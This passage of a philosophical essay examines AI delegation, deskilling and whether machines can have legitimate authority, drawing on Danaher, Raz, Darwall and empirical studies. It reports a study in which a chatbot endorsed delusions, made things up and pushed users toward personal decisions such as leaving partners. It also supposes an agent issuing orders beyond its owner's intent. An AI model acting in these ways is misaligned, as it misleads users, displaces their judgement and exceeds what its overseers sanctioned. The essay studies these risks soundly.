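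The rule would forbid much current practice. The bank's program could estimate that the plumber has an 18% chance of defaulting, but it could not label her a bad risk. Robbins told Delta, the newspaper of Delft University of Technology, that people should not delegate any decision that requires an explanation, such as an accusation of fraud. He spoke days after the Dutch government resigned because the authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of child benefit fraud.

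### How aims change

Delegating a task to a machine can affect people's aims, because people often find out what they want while trying to get it. Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to find a care home for her father, costing less than £1,200 a week and within half an hour's drive. The agent compares two hundred homes and finds the best one that meets her conditions. If she had visited homes with him instead, she might have seen him cheer up only at one with a vegetable garden, fifty minutes away, and decided that the drive mattered less than she had thought.

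A more capable agent might ask whether her father likes gardening. That would help her, but the agent would also have helped form her aim. The same is true of software that works out people's preferences from their behaviour. Suppose a streaming service wants its users to rate what they watch as highly as possible. Mary gives documentaries 9 out of 10 and crime dramas 6, but the service has very few documentaries. It could buy more, or it could keep recommending crime dramas until she gives them 8. Her average rating rises either way, so a company that looks only at ratings can't tell whether it has served her taste or changed it.

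Writing assistants can also shift opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those given an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey moved towards it.

Models also give moral advice. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl found that the chatbot gave conflicting answers about whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They showed each of 767 Americans one of these answers before asking for their own judgement. People's judgements moved towards the advice even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and 80% said they would have judged the same way without it.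 Any who were wrong about that could not have guarded against the influence.

Fenoglio's *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) implies that these people still made the judgement. It argues that making a claim means taking on a commitment that other people can challenge, and that only the humans in a conversation with a language model do so, however capable the model is. It leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI that standing. Even if Fenoglio is right, his argument establishes only who is committed to a moral view. A man may be fully committed to a chatbot's opinion of his wife without ever having thought about it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Humans Lose When We Let AI Decide* warns of a society in which this is normal and people treat the output of a calculation as the answer to what is right.

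The division between means and ends is not stable, because people can make the final decision about their aims and still take most of the content of those aims from software. Whether that is a loss depends partly on where their aims would otherwise have come from, since people have always borrowed aims from parents, priests and advertisements.

### Danaher's argument

Weizenbaum thought many people would be glad to give up choosing. In a 1985 interview quoted by Today in Science History, he called dependence on computers the most extreme example of using technology to escape "the burden of acting as an independent agent". The Irish philosopher John Danaher later made a similar worry into a formal argument, which appeared online in 2017 and in print in 2019. Danaher, in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, argues as follows:

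1. Anything that suppresses people's moral agency threatens some of the foundational values of our civilisation.
2. The direction in which robotics and AI are developing makes it reasonable to expect that they will suppress people's moral agency.
3. So it is reasonable to expect that they will threaten those values.

A *moral agent* can act on moral reasons and answer for what it does, while a *moral patient* can be wronged or benefited, whether or not it can act morally. Most adults are both, and Danaher does not think automation will change that. He claims that people can exercise their agency more or less, and that automation will lead them to exercise it less. He gives the example of a student who reads an argument for giving to charity, tests it, finds it convincing and reorganises her life around it. She exercises her agency much more than someone who lets other people look after him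 and never asks what he ought to do. Danaher compares moral agency to a muscle that wastes away without exercise.

He supports the first premise in three ways. Philosophers in the tradition of Aristotle hold that living well means developing traits such as courage and honesty, which takes practice. Liberal states treat their citizens as capable of running their own lives, so they need a justification for interfering. And much moral progress, including the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women, consisted of recognising the agency of people who had been denied it.

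One objection to the argument about liberal states is that rights usually protect an ability whether or not a person uses it. A citizen who has never voted, for example, still has the right to vote. Danaher can answer that people who seldom make choices may stop caring about the rights that protect choice, but that is a prediction about public opinion, and he offers no evidence for it.

Danaher spends more time on the second premise. Losing agency in one area of life need not matter. If self-driving cars take over the roads, people no longer exercise care and consideration as drivers, but they can use the time for something more important. He therefore has to show that people will lose agency in most areas of life at once, and he discusses work, government and private life.

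At work, people provide for their families, meet other people's needs and develop virtues. If machines do most jobs, a state could pay everyone a basic income, but Danaher thinks this would make people more like recipients of a benefit and less like agents who earned their living. They might turn to public affairs instead, but officials increasingly rely on algorithms that citizens can't follow. That would leave private life, where dating services now suggest partners and fitness trackers prompt and reward exercise. Someone who relies on a tracker in this way may get fit without developing much perseverance.

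Danaher's best example is an official who approves an algorithm's recommendation to refuse someone welfare because she may be committing fraud. The official has the authority to reject the recommendation, so in a minimal sense he makes the decision. But if he doesn't understand the reasons for the recommendation and is unable or unwilling to question it, he is a rubber stamp who keeps the status of a moral agent but barely exercises his agency. Even if the algorithm is right and she is committing fraud, the official has made no moral judgement about her case.

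### Chan's objections

In *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity*, the philosopher Berman Chan replied that Danaher had left two assumptions undefended. The first is that AI will be friendly, since people will become its passive beneficiaries only if it is. Chan argues that highly advanced AI with other goals might compete with people for resources. It would then either destroy them, which would be a far worse problem than passivity, or provoke them to resist, which would require a great deal of moral agency.

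Danaher can accept this and make his argument conditional. Companies and governments buy software that refuses welfare claims or suggests partners because it does roughly what they want, and he worries about what happens if it keeps doing so. This software is not trying to take over. It would also be strange to feel reassured about human agency because an AI might become powerful enough to force people into a war for survival.

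Chan's second objection is more damaging. Danaher shows that AI assistants will tempt people to hand over their personal decisions, but his argument also requires that most people give in, and he doesn't show that they will. Chan thinks many would refuse, and he appeals to a thought experiment from 1974, in which the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experience she wanted for the rest of her life. Many readers say they would not plug in, because they want to live their own lives and have real traits of character. Chan argues that people with those wishes would also turn down an assistant that ran their lives for them. He admits that they might give in when actually offered one, but thinks Danaher has to show that they would.

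People's answers to Nozick's question may not be a good guide to this. Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010), asking students to imagine learning that they had been in the machine all along and could now leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay. Some of the reluctance to plug in therefore seems to be reluctance to change. People also don't decide all at once to rely on an AI assistant for life. A woman might ask one to word a difficult email, then to suggest a present for her sister, then to tell her whether the sister was being unreasonable. By the time she depended on it, keeping it would be the familiar option.

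### Losing the skill to judge

Since Chan asked for evidence, some has appeared on skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had started to use AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

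A fall of six percentage points in three months is large, but the study did not assign patients at random, so the patients examined without AI in the second period may have differed from those in the earlier period in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The centres also performed many more colonoscopies in the second period, counting those done with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed.

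Experiments with learners have stronger designs. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly gave some of nearly a thousand Turkish school pupils access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chat interface did 48% better in practice than pupils without AI, but 17% worse in an exam that everyone took unaided. Pupils whose version gave hints instead of answers did far better in practice than those without AI, and about as well in the exam.

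Adults learning on the job can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library they had not used before. Those with an AI assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. People who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who simply let it write the code.

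In these cases people lost a skill, or never acquired it, because software did the part of the work that would have exercised it. That supports Danaher's comparison with a muscle. But finding adenomas is not moral agency, and a doctor who has become worse at it can still care about her patients and discuss with them whether a treatment is worth its risks. Most people cannot navigate by the stars, and few would say this gives them less control over their lives.

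Losing a skill reduces a person's agency when she needed it to make her own judgements. The welfare official rubber-stamps decisions partly because he can't assess the evidence of fraud himself. If he had once investigated claims but forgotten how, deskilling would have taken away his ability to disagree as well as his ability to do the work.

### What people hand over in conversation

The most direct evidence on personal decisions comes from conversations with Anthropic's Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) call people *situationally disempowered* to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not authentically theirs, or act against their own values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could persuade her that the forest is scrubland, or pressure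 her into putting economic growth ahead of conservation when she cares more about conservation. Or she could be short of time, ask the AI to write her comment to the council, and send something that doesn't express her view.

Researchers can't see a person's values in a chat transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They searched 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 for ones in which the AI confirmed doubtful beliefs, or in which users handed it moral judgements or personal decisions. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a test set, more than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

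Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI endorsed delusions or made things up, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe delegation of moral judgements and of personal actions each occurred in fewer than one in 1,000. Moderate cases were more common, and their frequency depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did roughly 5% of those about health and well-being and less than 1% of those about software development.

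In some of these conversations, users repeatedly asked whether a partner was manipulating them, and the AI called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages for them to send, with instructions about how many hours to wait before replying. Users rarely objected. Most had asked for these judgements or messages, which fits Danaher's view that people would hand over their decisions willingly.

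Evidence that someone had acted against their own values was much rarer. Sharma and colleagues found it in 0.018% of conversations, about 270 of the 1.5 million. Typically, a user sent a message the AI had written, then came back to say it had been a mistake. The phrase "it wasn't me" recurred. The true figure is probably higher, since people who regret a message may not return to tell the chatbot. The researchers found no confirmed cases in which users had adopted value judgements that weren't their own, but someone who had done so might never notice.

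Two other findings are less reassuring for Chan. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this could reflect a change in who submitted ratings. Users also rated the conversations with such potential more favourably than average. If people like having their decisions made for them, a company that trains its models on users' approval may produce models that make more decisions for them.

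None of this shows that most people hand their judgement over to AI. The study counted conversations, not people, so a few heavy users could account for many of the worst cases. It also had no comparison group. Some users who asked Claude whether to leave their husbands would otherwise have asked an opinionated friend or a fortune-teller. A shy man who asks for help with a message, likes the result and sends it may count as a case of potential disempowerment, even though the message says what he wanted to say. The lead authors worked at Anthropic, which gave them access to data that outsiders lack but also had an interest in the results. Danaher's crisis had not arrived in private life by the end of 2025, though some people were behaving as he predicted.

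### Delegation that enlarges agency

Handing over a task can also give people more control over their lives. Disabled activists in the independent living movement, which grew up in the United States in the 1960s and 1970s, held that independence means deciding how things are done, even if someone else does them. A man who can't use his hands can still decide what he eats and when by directing an assistant to cook his dinner. He would have less agency in an institution that set his menu and mealtimes, even though he does none of the cooking in either case.

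Software can play the assistant's part. In *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis*, Nicholas Card and colleagues (2024) described a 45-year-old man who could barely speak intelligibly because of motor neurone disease. They implanted electrodes in his brain, and software worked out from the signals which words he was trying to say and read them aloud in a voice modelled on his own. It chose from a vocabulary of 125,000 words and identified 97.5% of his words correctly. He used it for more than 248 hours of conversation, at about 32 words a minute. The software does much of the work of speaking, since it guesses every word, but it carries out an intention he already has.

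The same tool can have opposite effects on different people's agency. A self-driving car takes over a task that a sighted driver could have done, but it lets a blind woman decide to visit a friend without asking for a lift. Danaher counts the end of driving as a loss of agency in that domain, but she would gain agency from it. His argument needs a way to add up such gains and losses, and he doesn't provide one.

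People who are not disabled can also benefit from losing tasks they never wanted. Danaher accepts that many jobs are miserable and that having to earn a living restricts people's choices. His claim that a basic income would make people passive is doubtful. A retired teacher living on a pension that others pay for may spend her days running a food bank. How people would use their freedom is partly an empirical question. For *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt and colleagues gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 who received $50 a month. The group that received $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours less a week than the other group, and leisure took up the largest share of the extra time.

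The shift toward leisure gives Danaher's fear only limited support, because 1.3 hours is a small change and time-use surveys count an afternoon with one's children as leisure. The participants also lived in a society where most people had jobs, so the experiment can't show how people would behave if paid work disappeared.

The man with the implant knows what he wants to say and can tell when the software gets it wrong, whereas the official has no view of his own for the algorithm to carry out. Delegation gives people more agency when they have aims and can tell whether the software serves those aims, and both depend on what they have learned.

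### The case for learning under perfect AI

Yao (2026) argues in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* that people would still need to learn even if AI could do every task perfectly. Many defences of education rely on the errors AI makes, so they weaken as AI improves. Yao instead assumes an AI that makes no errors. Once somebody has given it a goal and constraints, it chooses the best means, respects privacy, avoids bias and explains how its output follows from the goal.

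People still have to set an algorithm's goals. A city could use AI to manage traffic for faster journeys, safer pedestrians, cleaner air or quieter streets. The AI could predict the consequences of each choice, but even a perfectly accurate forecast would not determine which the city should prefer. Yao thinks people have to learn how to make such choices, especially how to notice when a number they can measure has replaced their original purpose. If software always presents them with a ready-made goal, they may forget that they could have chosen a different one.

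Yao wants people to keep five capacities: choosing aims, giving reasons for relying on an algorithm's output, contesting that output, refusing automation and rebuilding the practice without it, and taking part in activities where people learn judgement from one another. Junior doctors, for example, learn how to handle uncertainty by discussing difficult cases with their seniors. If an AI supplied the right diagnosis beforehand, the patient would be no worse off, but the junior doctors would miss the discussion.

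Yao calls the loss of these capacities *capacity dissolution* and distinguishes it from deskilling. A doctor who stops calculating risk scores by hand has lost a skill. If nobody in her hospital can explain why it uses the scores, or change the decision when a patient objects, the hospital has lost a more important capacity, even if the scores are all correct. The early signs can look like progress. A school sees its pupils' essays improve and only later discovers that the pupils can't defend the claims in them. Yao would have teachers ask pupils to justify their sources or answer an objection, whether or not they had used AI.

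Not everyone needs every capacity. Patients don't have to understand how a diagnostic model works, as long as they can get reasons they understand and reach someone who can act on an objection. Yao also warns against making things difficult for the sake of it. Asking a user to state her goal before an AI starts work may help her think, but a form that a blind applicant can't read only excludes her.

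One reply is that perfect AI could take over some of these capacities too. A tenant who wants to contest a housing decision could have her own AI find the flaw and write the appeal, probably better than she could after years of study. Contesting a decision would then require much less learning than Yao supposes. She would still have to care about the outcome and know whether the appeal expressed what she meant, but those are modest requirements. Taking part is harder to delegate, because a junior doctor can't acquire judgement by sending an AI to the meeting. Whether the doctor will need that judgement when the AI is always right depends on how much of her work consists of choosing aims.

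Yao's argument centres on who sets the goals, and Yao assumes the answer by defining the perfect AI as having no rightful authority to decide which purposes should govern or whose interests should count. This is reasonable in an argument about perfect execution, since carrying out a goal flawlessly gives nobody the right to choose it. But someone who thinks a wise enough machine ought to choose the goals as well will reject the definition and ask why wisdom would not give it that right.

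## Authority: whether a machine can have the right to be obeyed

A machine with a right to choose people's goals would have authority over those people. Wisdom alone might not give it that right, because people can have good reason to believe someone without having a duty to obey her. A geologist has *theoretical authority* about rocks, so people should generally believe what she says about them. A police officer directing traffic has *practical authority*, so drivers have a duty to obey him.

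A gang that controls a street has *de facto authority* because people follow its orders. Robots have had it too, in experiments where people followed their instructions. *Legitimate authority* is a right to be obeyed, and being obeyed doesn't prove that one has this right. It is much less clear whether a machine could have legitimate authority.

A command gives people a different kind of reason from a request. Adams, in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, compares a colleague who asks someone to attend a meeting with a boss who orders her to. She can weigh the request against her other work, but the order settles the matter as far as her job is concerned. Its force comes from the boss's position, not the merits of the meeting. Similarly, a parent who sends a child to bed "because I told you to" offers no evidence that sleep is good for children, and the child would have no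 duty to go if a stranger said the same thing.

### Wolff's argument against all authority

The American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff argued in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970) that state authority is incompatible with individual autonomy. He defined authority as a right to command, which gives other people a duty to do something simply because they were told to. He defined autonomy as taking responsibility for one's own actions, which requires making the final judgement about what one ought to do. Wolff thought that everyone who can reason and choose has a duty to be autonomous, but that someone who obeys an order simply because it is an order lets another person make that judgement. He concluded that no state can have legitimate authority, however good its laws are.

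An autonomous person can still do what she is told. Wolff imagined a passenger on a sinking ship who follows the captain's orders because disobeying them would cause confusion. She has decided for herself that complying is best, so she has not accepted a duty to obey. She could follow a program's instructions for the same kind of reason. On Wolff's view, neither a machine nor a parliament can have a right to be obeyed, so people who delegate decisions to machines would not be giving up a right to command, because they never had one.

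In *Notes on Anarchism II*, William Vallicella objects to Wolff's view on the grounds that some people don't know what is good for them. The view seems to imply that wise parents wrong a teenager when they order her to do something for her own good. Wolff could answer that a teenager can't yet take full responsibility for herself, but adults also misjudge their interests.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought Wolff had misunderstood autonomy. In Raz's view, a person can exercise her own judgement by recognising that somebody else decides certain matters better. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, quotes Raz's view that she keeps her "ultimate self-reliance" because her own judgement leads her to accept the authority. Wolff's passenger also used her judgement when she followed the captain, but Raz, unlike Wolff, thinks such a judgement can put her under a duty that holds even when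 she would have chosen another lifeboat.

### Raz's service conception

In *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, Owens quotes Raz's remark that authority "removes the decision from one person to another". Raz thought this could be legitimate if it served the person who gave up the decision, so he called his theory the *service conception*. He set it out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) and revised it in 2006.

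Suppose a city's ambulance service uses software to send crews to patients. A man with chest pain and a woman who may be having a stroke call at the same moment. Crew A is 4 minutes from the man and 6 from the woman, while crew B is 5 minutes from the man and 15 from the woman. If each crew went to its nearest patient, both would drive to the man. If they agreed by radio that the closer crew should take him, crew A would go to the man and crew B would take 15 minutes to reach the woman. The software requires crew A to leave its nearest patient to crew B and drive to the woman, so a crew reaches the man after 5 minutes and the woman after 6.

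The *dependence thesis* holds that an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to its subjects and are relevant to what they should do. Ambulance crews already have reason to reach patients in time, so the software should work from travel times and symptoms. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, explains that an authority may also consider its own administrative needs, as long as it acts primarily on its subjects' reasons. But suppose the service had set the software to maximize the number of patients reached within eight minutes. Sending a crew to someone who had already waited nine minutes would not raise that number, although the crew would still have every reason to go.

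The *normal justification thesis* sets out the usual way to show that one person has authority over another. The person subject to the authority must be someone who would probably comply better with the reasons that apply to her by accepting its directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Crew A can't see where the other ambulances are, so it will usually do more for the city's patients by following the software. The software can meet this condition even if it makes some mistakes, because the comparison covers all the occasions on which the crew would follow it. The software might not have authority over an experienced controller who can see every ambulance and regularly makes better choices. Raz accepted this kind of result, and suggested that an expert pharmacologist might not be bound by the government's authority on drug safety.

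According to the *pre-emption thesis*, a directive replaces some of a person's reasons and is "not to be added to all other relevant reasons" when she decides what to do. The software's calculation already includes the fact that the man is closer to crew A, so if the crew weighed his closeness against the instruction to go to the woman, it would count the distance twice. Raz called a reason not to act on certain other reasons an *exclusionary reason*. The crew may still think the software is wrong, but it shouldn't act on the reasons that the directive replaces.

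Exclusionary reasons have limits. If the crew finds an injured child in the road, the instruction doesn't exclude the child's needs, because they played no part in the software's calculation. Raz also discussed whether an authority could lose its force when it made a clear mistake, meaning one that people can recognise without repeating the authority's reasoning. Such a mistake doesn't have to be large. If someone adds up thirty numbers and only one has a decimal fraction, a whole-number total must be wrong, even if only slightly, but an error of several thousand might stay hidden until somebody redid the sum. Similarly, a crew can recognise an address that doesn't exist, but it can't tell whether the software has chosen the best ambulance without redoing the calculation for the whole city.

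Quigley thinks Raz's own reasoning doesn't support exclusionary reasons. If authority is justified by its results, people should defer in whatever way produces the best results. Quigley argues that a habit of obeying the state automatically, but not unconditionally, is likely to do better than excluding one's own reasons. A crew with such a habit would usually follow the software but depart from it when something seemed wrong. As the arithmetic of overriding showed, these departures help only if the crew is good enough at recognising mistakes. Crews also depend on one another to follow the plan, so an exception that looks sensible to one crew may leave another crew's patient without an ambulance.

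The *independence condition* requires that, on the matter in question, conforming to reason be better than deciding for oneself without the help of authority. Ambulance dispatch meets this condition, because choosing which street to drive down doesn't make a paramedic's life more her own. But suppose the crew reaches a man with terminal cancer who has fallen and wants to stay at home. A program correctly predicts that he would live three weeks longer in hospital. Even if hospital would be the better choice on balance, it may matter more that he decides how to spend the end of his life. Raz thought that autonomous people partly create what is valuable in their lives by choosing projects and relationships, so they can have reason to make a choice themselves even when someone else would choose better.

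Better software can't remove a role that people have for this reason. But the role is fairly narrow, because it covers only decisions whose value depends on the person making them herself. The condition also requires people to weigh the value of deciding for themselves against the value of getting the decision right. Placani points out that they may be unable to do this, in which case they can't tell whether the authority is legitimate.

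### Whether a machine could meet Raz's conditions

None of Raz's conditions requires the authority to be human. He states the normal justification thesis in terms of one person's authority over another, but the ambulance software could satisfy it as well as a human dispatcher could. Raz compared following an authority with being guided by a technical device. Other philosophers have applied his theory beyond governments, and *Theories of Normative Legitimacy Beyond the State* (2025) discusses it as a model for judging non-state regulators.

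One doubt about extending Raz's account of authority to machines concerns his dependence thesis. Kirby describes the thesis as requiring commands to come from the authority's own attempt to weigh its subjects' reasons. If such an attempt requires understanding why strokes matter, software that issues directives about stroke patients may not be capable of it. Raz's wording, however, requires only that directives be based on the right reasons, and directives calculated from symptoms and travel times can meet that requirement.

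The other doubt is whether a machine can claim legitimacy. According to *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), a preprint on law created with generative AI, philosophers of law commonly follow Raz in thinking that an authority issues directives with a claim to legitimacy. The words "go to 14 Mill Road" on a screen carry no such claim unless it is made on behalf of the ambulance service. On the basis of either doubt, a critic could say that the service has the authority and exercises it through the software. So a machine could have authority on Raz's terms if authority requires neither understanding nor a sincere claim to be entitled to it.

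### Being right and being the boss

The political philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he answers the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies the point to superintelligent AI. Even if such a system demonstrably produced better policies, people would need a further reason to think it had the right to govern them.

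Estlund argues that political power needs a justification that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view. People can reasonably worry that even well-informed experts have biases that nobody has yet identified. They could have the same worry about a program that learned from past decisions.

Raz can explain some of the examples that make Estlund's point attractive. A neighbour who knows more about nutrition has no right to order someone to eat vegetables, but Raz's independence condition already explains why, because what to have for dinner is largely a person's own business. A better test is a case where people have little reason to decide for themselves. Suppose a programmer writes dispatch software at home that is better than the city's, and starts radioing its instructions to ambulance crews. As long as most crews follow the official software, a crew that followed hers would disrupt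 the plan, so Raz can say her instructions fail the normal justification thesis. But if every crew switched to her software at once and patients did better, the software would seem to meet his conditions for authority, although nobody had appointed her or approved it.

Scott Hershovitz, in *The Role of Authority* (2011), argues that people have authority as chefs, teachers or parents because they occupy those roles in practices that can be justified. Being able to do the job isn't enough, so a brilliant cook who wanders into a restaurant's kitchen doesn't outrank the chef. On this view, the programmer lacks such a role. The view also suggests that software could acquire authority if the city decided, for good reasons and by a fair procedure, to put it in the dispatcher's role.

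Estlund's objection refutes the claim that accuracy alone confers authority, but his own theory leaves room for a machine to have authority. He imagines a flight attendant who takes charge after a plane crash and orders a passenger to help the injured. The passenger has never agreed to obey her, but it would be wrong of him to refuse, and Estlund thinks this is enough to put him under her authority. If the cabin crew were unconscious and an automated system gave the same instructions, refusing might be just as wrong.

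### Darwall on commands and accountability

Stephen Darwall argues that Raz's conditions can be met without anyone having practical authority. He imagines that he would save better for his retirement if he did whatever a financial expert told him to. He would be unwise to ignore the expert, but he would have no obligation to obey her. If he spent the money on a boat, she might think him foolish, but he would not have violated any right of hers. *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011) sets out the example and Raz's reply.

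Darwall holds that a command is *second-personal*, meaning that one person addresses a demand to another and has the standing to hold him to account if he ignores it. He argues in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011) that the benefits of obeying don't create that standing, so he calls them "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. An offer of money for believing that the moon is made of cheese gives someone a reason to want the belief, but it isn't evidence that the belief is true. Similarly, the benefits of following the dispatch software give crews a reason to act as if it had authority, but may not show that it does.

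Raz replied that the financial expert has only theoretical authority. Once Darwall believes her about which pension fund to choose, she no longer knows better than he does what he should do, so she doesn't meet the normal justification thesis. Raz made an exception for instructions that coordinate people or settle a vague boundary. Star and Delmas (2011) side with Raz against what they consider Darwall's strongest criticism, although they prefer an account of authority different from both Raz's and Darwall's.

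Raz's reply separates software that advises people from software that coordinates them, though both might seem to have equally good claims to authority. Suppose a program tells a doctor that a child needs 40 milligrams of a drug. If she has good reason to trust it, she now knows the right dose, but her duty to give it comes from her duty to the child. Dispatch software can itself change what a crew should do, since crew A should go to the woman partly because the software has sent crew B to the man. A traffic light can have a better claim to practical authority than a brilliant medical program, because drivers need it to determine who goes first. Intelligence therefore matters less to practical authority than one might expect, and a superintelligent program with nothing to coordinate would still only give advice.

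Darwall's point about accountability also applies to dispatch. If crew A ignores the instruction and has a cigarette, the software can record the delay and lower the crew's rating, but only the patients, the other crews and the ambulance service are entitled to demand an explanation. On Darwall's view, any practical authority belongs to people who can make such demands, and the software only passes on their orders. An AI system could have authority of its own only if it could take part in mutual accountability, which requires much more than dispatching well.

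### Commands and mutual recognition

Adams gives another reason to think that a machine can't command anybody. Someone who steps onto a pedestrian crossing gives drivers a duty to stop, whether or not she means to. A traffic officer who commands drivers to stop intends to put them under a duty, and intends them to accept it by recognising that intention. If a driver takes the officer's gesture for a joke, the command fails. Commands therefore require *mutual recognition* between whoever gives an order and whoever receives it. If software has no intentions, crews can obey what appears on the screen, but they can't recognise any intention to bind them.

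This relationship can also be valuable. Adams contrasts it with mere reliance, as when Immanuel Kant's neighbours planned their day around his regular walk. Kant didn't need to know that they were relying on him. But when a human dispatcher sends a crew to a house where a man has threatened people with a knife, she and the crew both know that she has put them at risk. The order is tolerable partly because she has taken their situation seriously. A program could include the knife in its calculation and even protect the crew better, but it would be more reliable without having any concern for them.

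People nevertheless treat some machines as giving orders. Engel (2026) notes in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that traffic lights replaced policemen long ago. A driver who stops at a red light at three in the morning recognises a rule that legislators made for people in her position, without needing to know she would be there. She doesn't suppose that the light intends anything. Ambulance crews could recognise the service's intention in the same way, so mutual recognition is compatible with commands that arrive through a machine.

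An AI agent that writes its own instructions is harder to classify. The service may have asked it only to improve response times, and the agent may have decided to order a crew to skip its break, which nobody at the service had in mind. If having a plan and giving someone an instruction to further that plan is enough for an intention, such an agent might be able to command. If an intention also requires consciousness, or an understanding of what a duty is, the instruction can bind the crew only if the service's general decision to use the agent covers it.

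### Knowing that the authority is reliable

In 2006 Raz added that "the legitimacy of an authority must be knowable to its subjects". If people can't form reliable beliefs about who has authority, they will follow a good authority only by luck. Suppose human dispatchers choose the wrong ambulance for 5% of calls and software does for 3%. A paramedic who attends 200 calls with each would expect ten mistakes from the humans and six from the software, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The ambulance service can compare 5,000 mistakes with 3,000 over 100,000 calls each. The paramedic can therefore know that the software is better only if she has good reason to trust the people who keep and publish the records.

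Kirby asks whether subjects must believe that an authority is legitimate, and finds support for both answers in Raz's writings. A paramedic, for example, may have seen good evidence for the software but wrongly remain convinced that it is useless. If authority requires her belief, the software has no authority over her, and stubborn people can escape a duty by refusing to be persuaded. If it doesn't, the software can bind her against her own judgement about whom to follow, and Raz can no longer answer Wolff by saying that people under authority still rely on their own judgement. Kirby thinks Raz must choose between this self-reliance and his view that a government may act on true beliefs about the good that some of its citizens don't share.

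Rost argues that the difficulty would be much greater with superintelligent AI. Raz doesn't require people to understand an authority's reasoning, but they must be able to judge its record for themselves. Rost thinks theories of government assume *cognitive comparability*, a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. Without it, people might be unable to tell whether a policy had worked. Rost judges a limited form of superintelligent government against six conditions, including legitimacy, accountability and people's ability to correct it, and finds that it fails four of them for reasons inherent in the arrangement.

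People can sometimes judge the results of a system that is far more capable than they are. Someone who loses every game to a chess program can know that it is the better player without understanding any of its moves, and a city can count how many stroke patients recover. Judging results is harder when a policy takes forty years to work, when people disagree about what success means, or when the system being judged also produces the figures. Rost's argument is therefore stronger against an AI that governs a country than against one that dispatches ambulances.

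Even a narrow system can follow principles that the people subject to it don't know about. Engel describes an experiment in which four advanced language models answered moral dilemmas about sacrificing one life to save several. All four favoured a bystander diverting a runaway trolley from five people towards one more often than human participants did. When the choice was to push a heavy man off a bridge to stop the trolley, or to save five patients at the expense of one who would otherwise have survived, Anthropic's Claude was very hesitant to intervene, whereas the other three models were quite willing.

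A model's answers to trolley problems may not predict how it would allocate ambulances. But an ambulance service that replaced one model with another could change whom it would sacrifice without the crews or the public noticing. Good average response times would not reveal the change. To tell whether a system meets the dependence thesis, crews need to know which reasons count in the system's decisions, as well as how often it succeeds.

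### Whose orders they are

In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) uses the title term for automated systems that people use to exercise power over others by "substantially determining" what they may know, what they may have and what their options will be. The term refers to power and doesn't imply that these systems have a right to be obeyed. For example, a bank that leases a car to a driver might have software disable it when she misses a payment. This increases the bank's power over her, because she can no longer hope that the bank will be slow to collect the debt.

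Lazar offers a rough test for whether the system or its owner holds the power. A system very likely has power over people if it can substantially affect them, could do otherwise, and isn't under another agent's effective control. Software that follows fixed rules is normally a tool of whoever installed it. If the ambulance service tells its software to minimise the total waiting time and can change that instruction, the service commands crew A to drive past the man with chest pain, even if no manager ever hears of him, just as a legislator commands drivers to stop at red lights without foreseeing each one. But if the software has learned its own priorities and works too fast and on too large a scale for the service to control it effectively, Lazar thinks the software itself may exercise power, even if it isn't conscious or a moral agent.

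Exercising power through software can concentrate it among fewer people. Lazar gives the example of COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. The chief executive of the company behind COMPAS could influence bail decisions in many jurisdictions at once by choosing one definition of fairness over another. Previously, anyone who wanted that kind of influence had to go through legislatures and courts.

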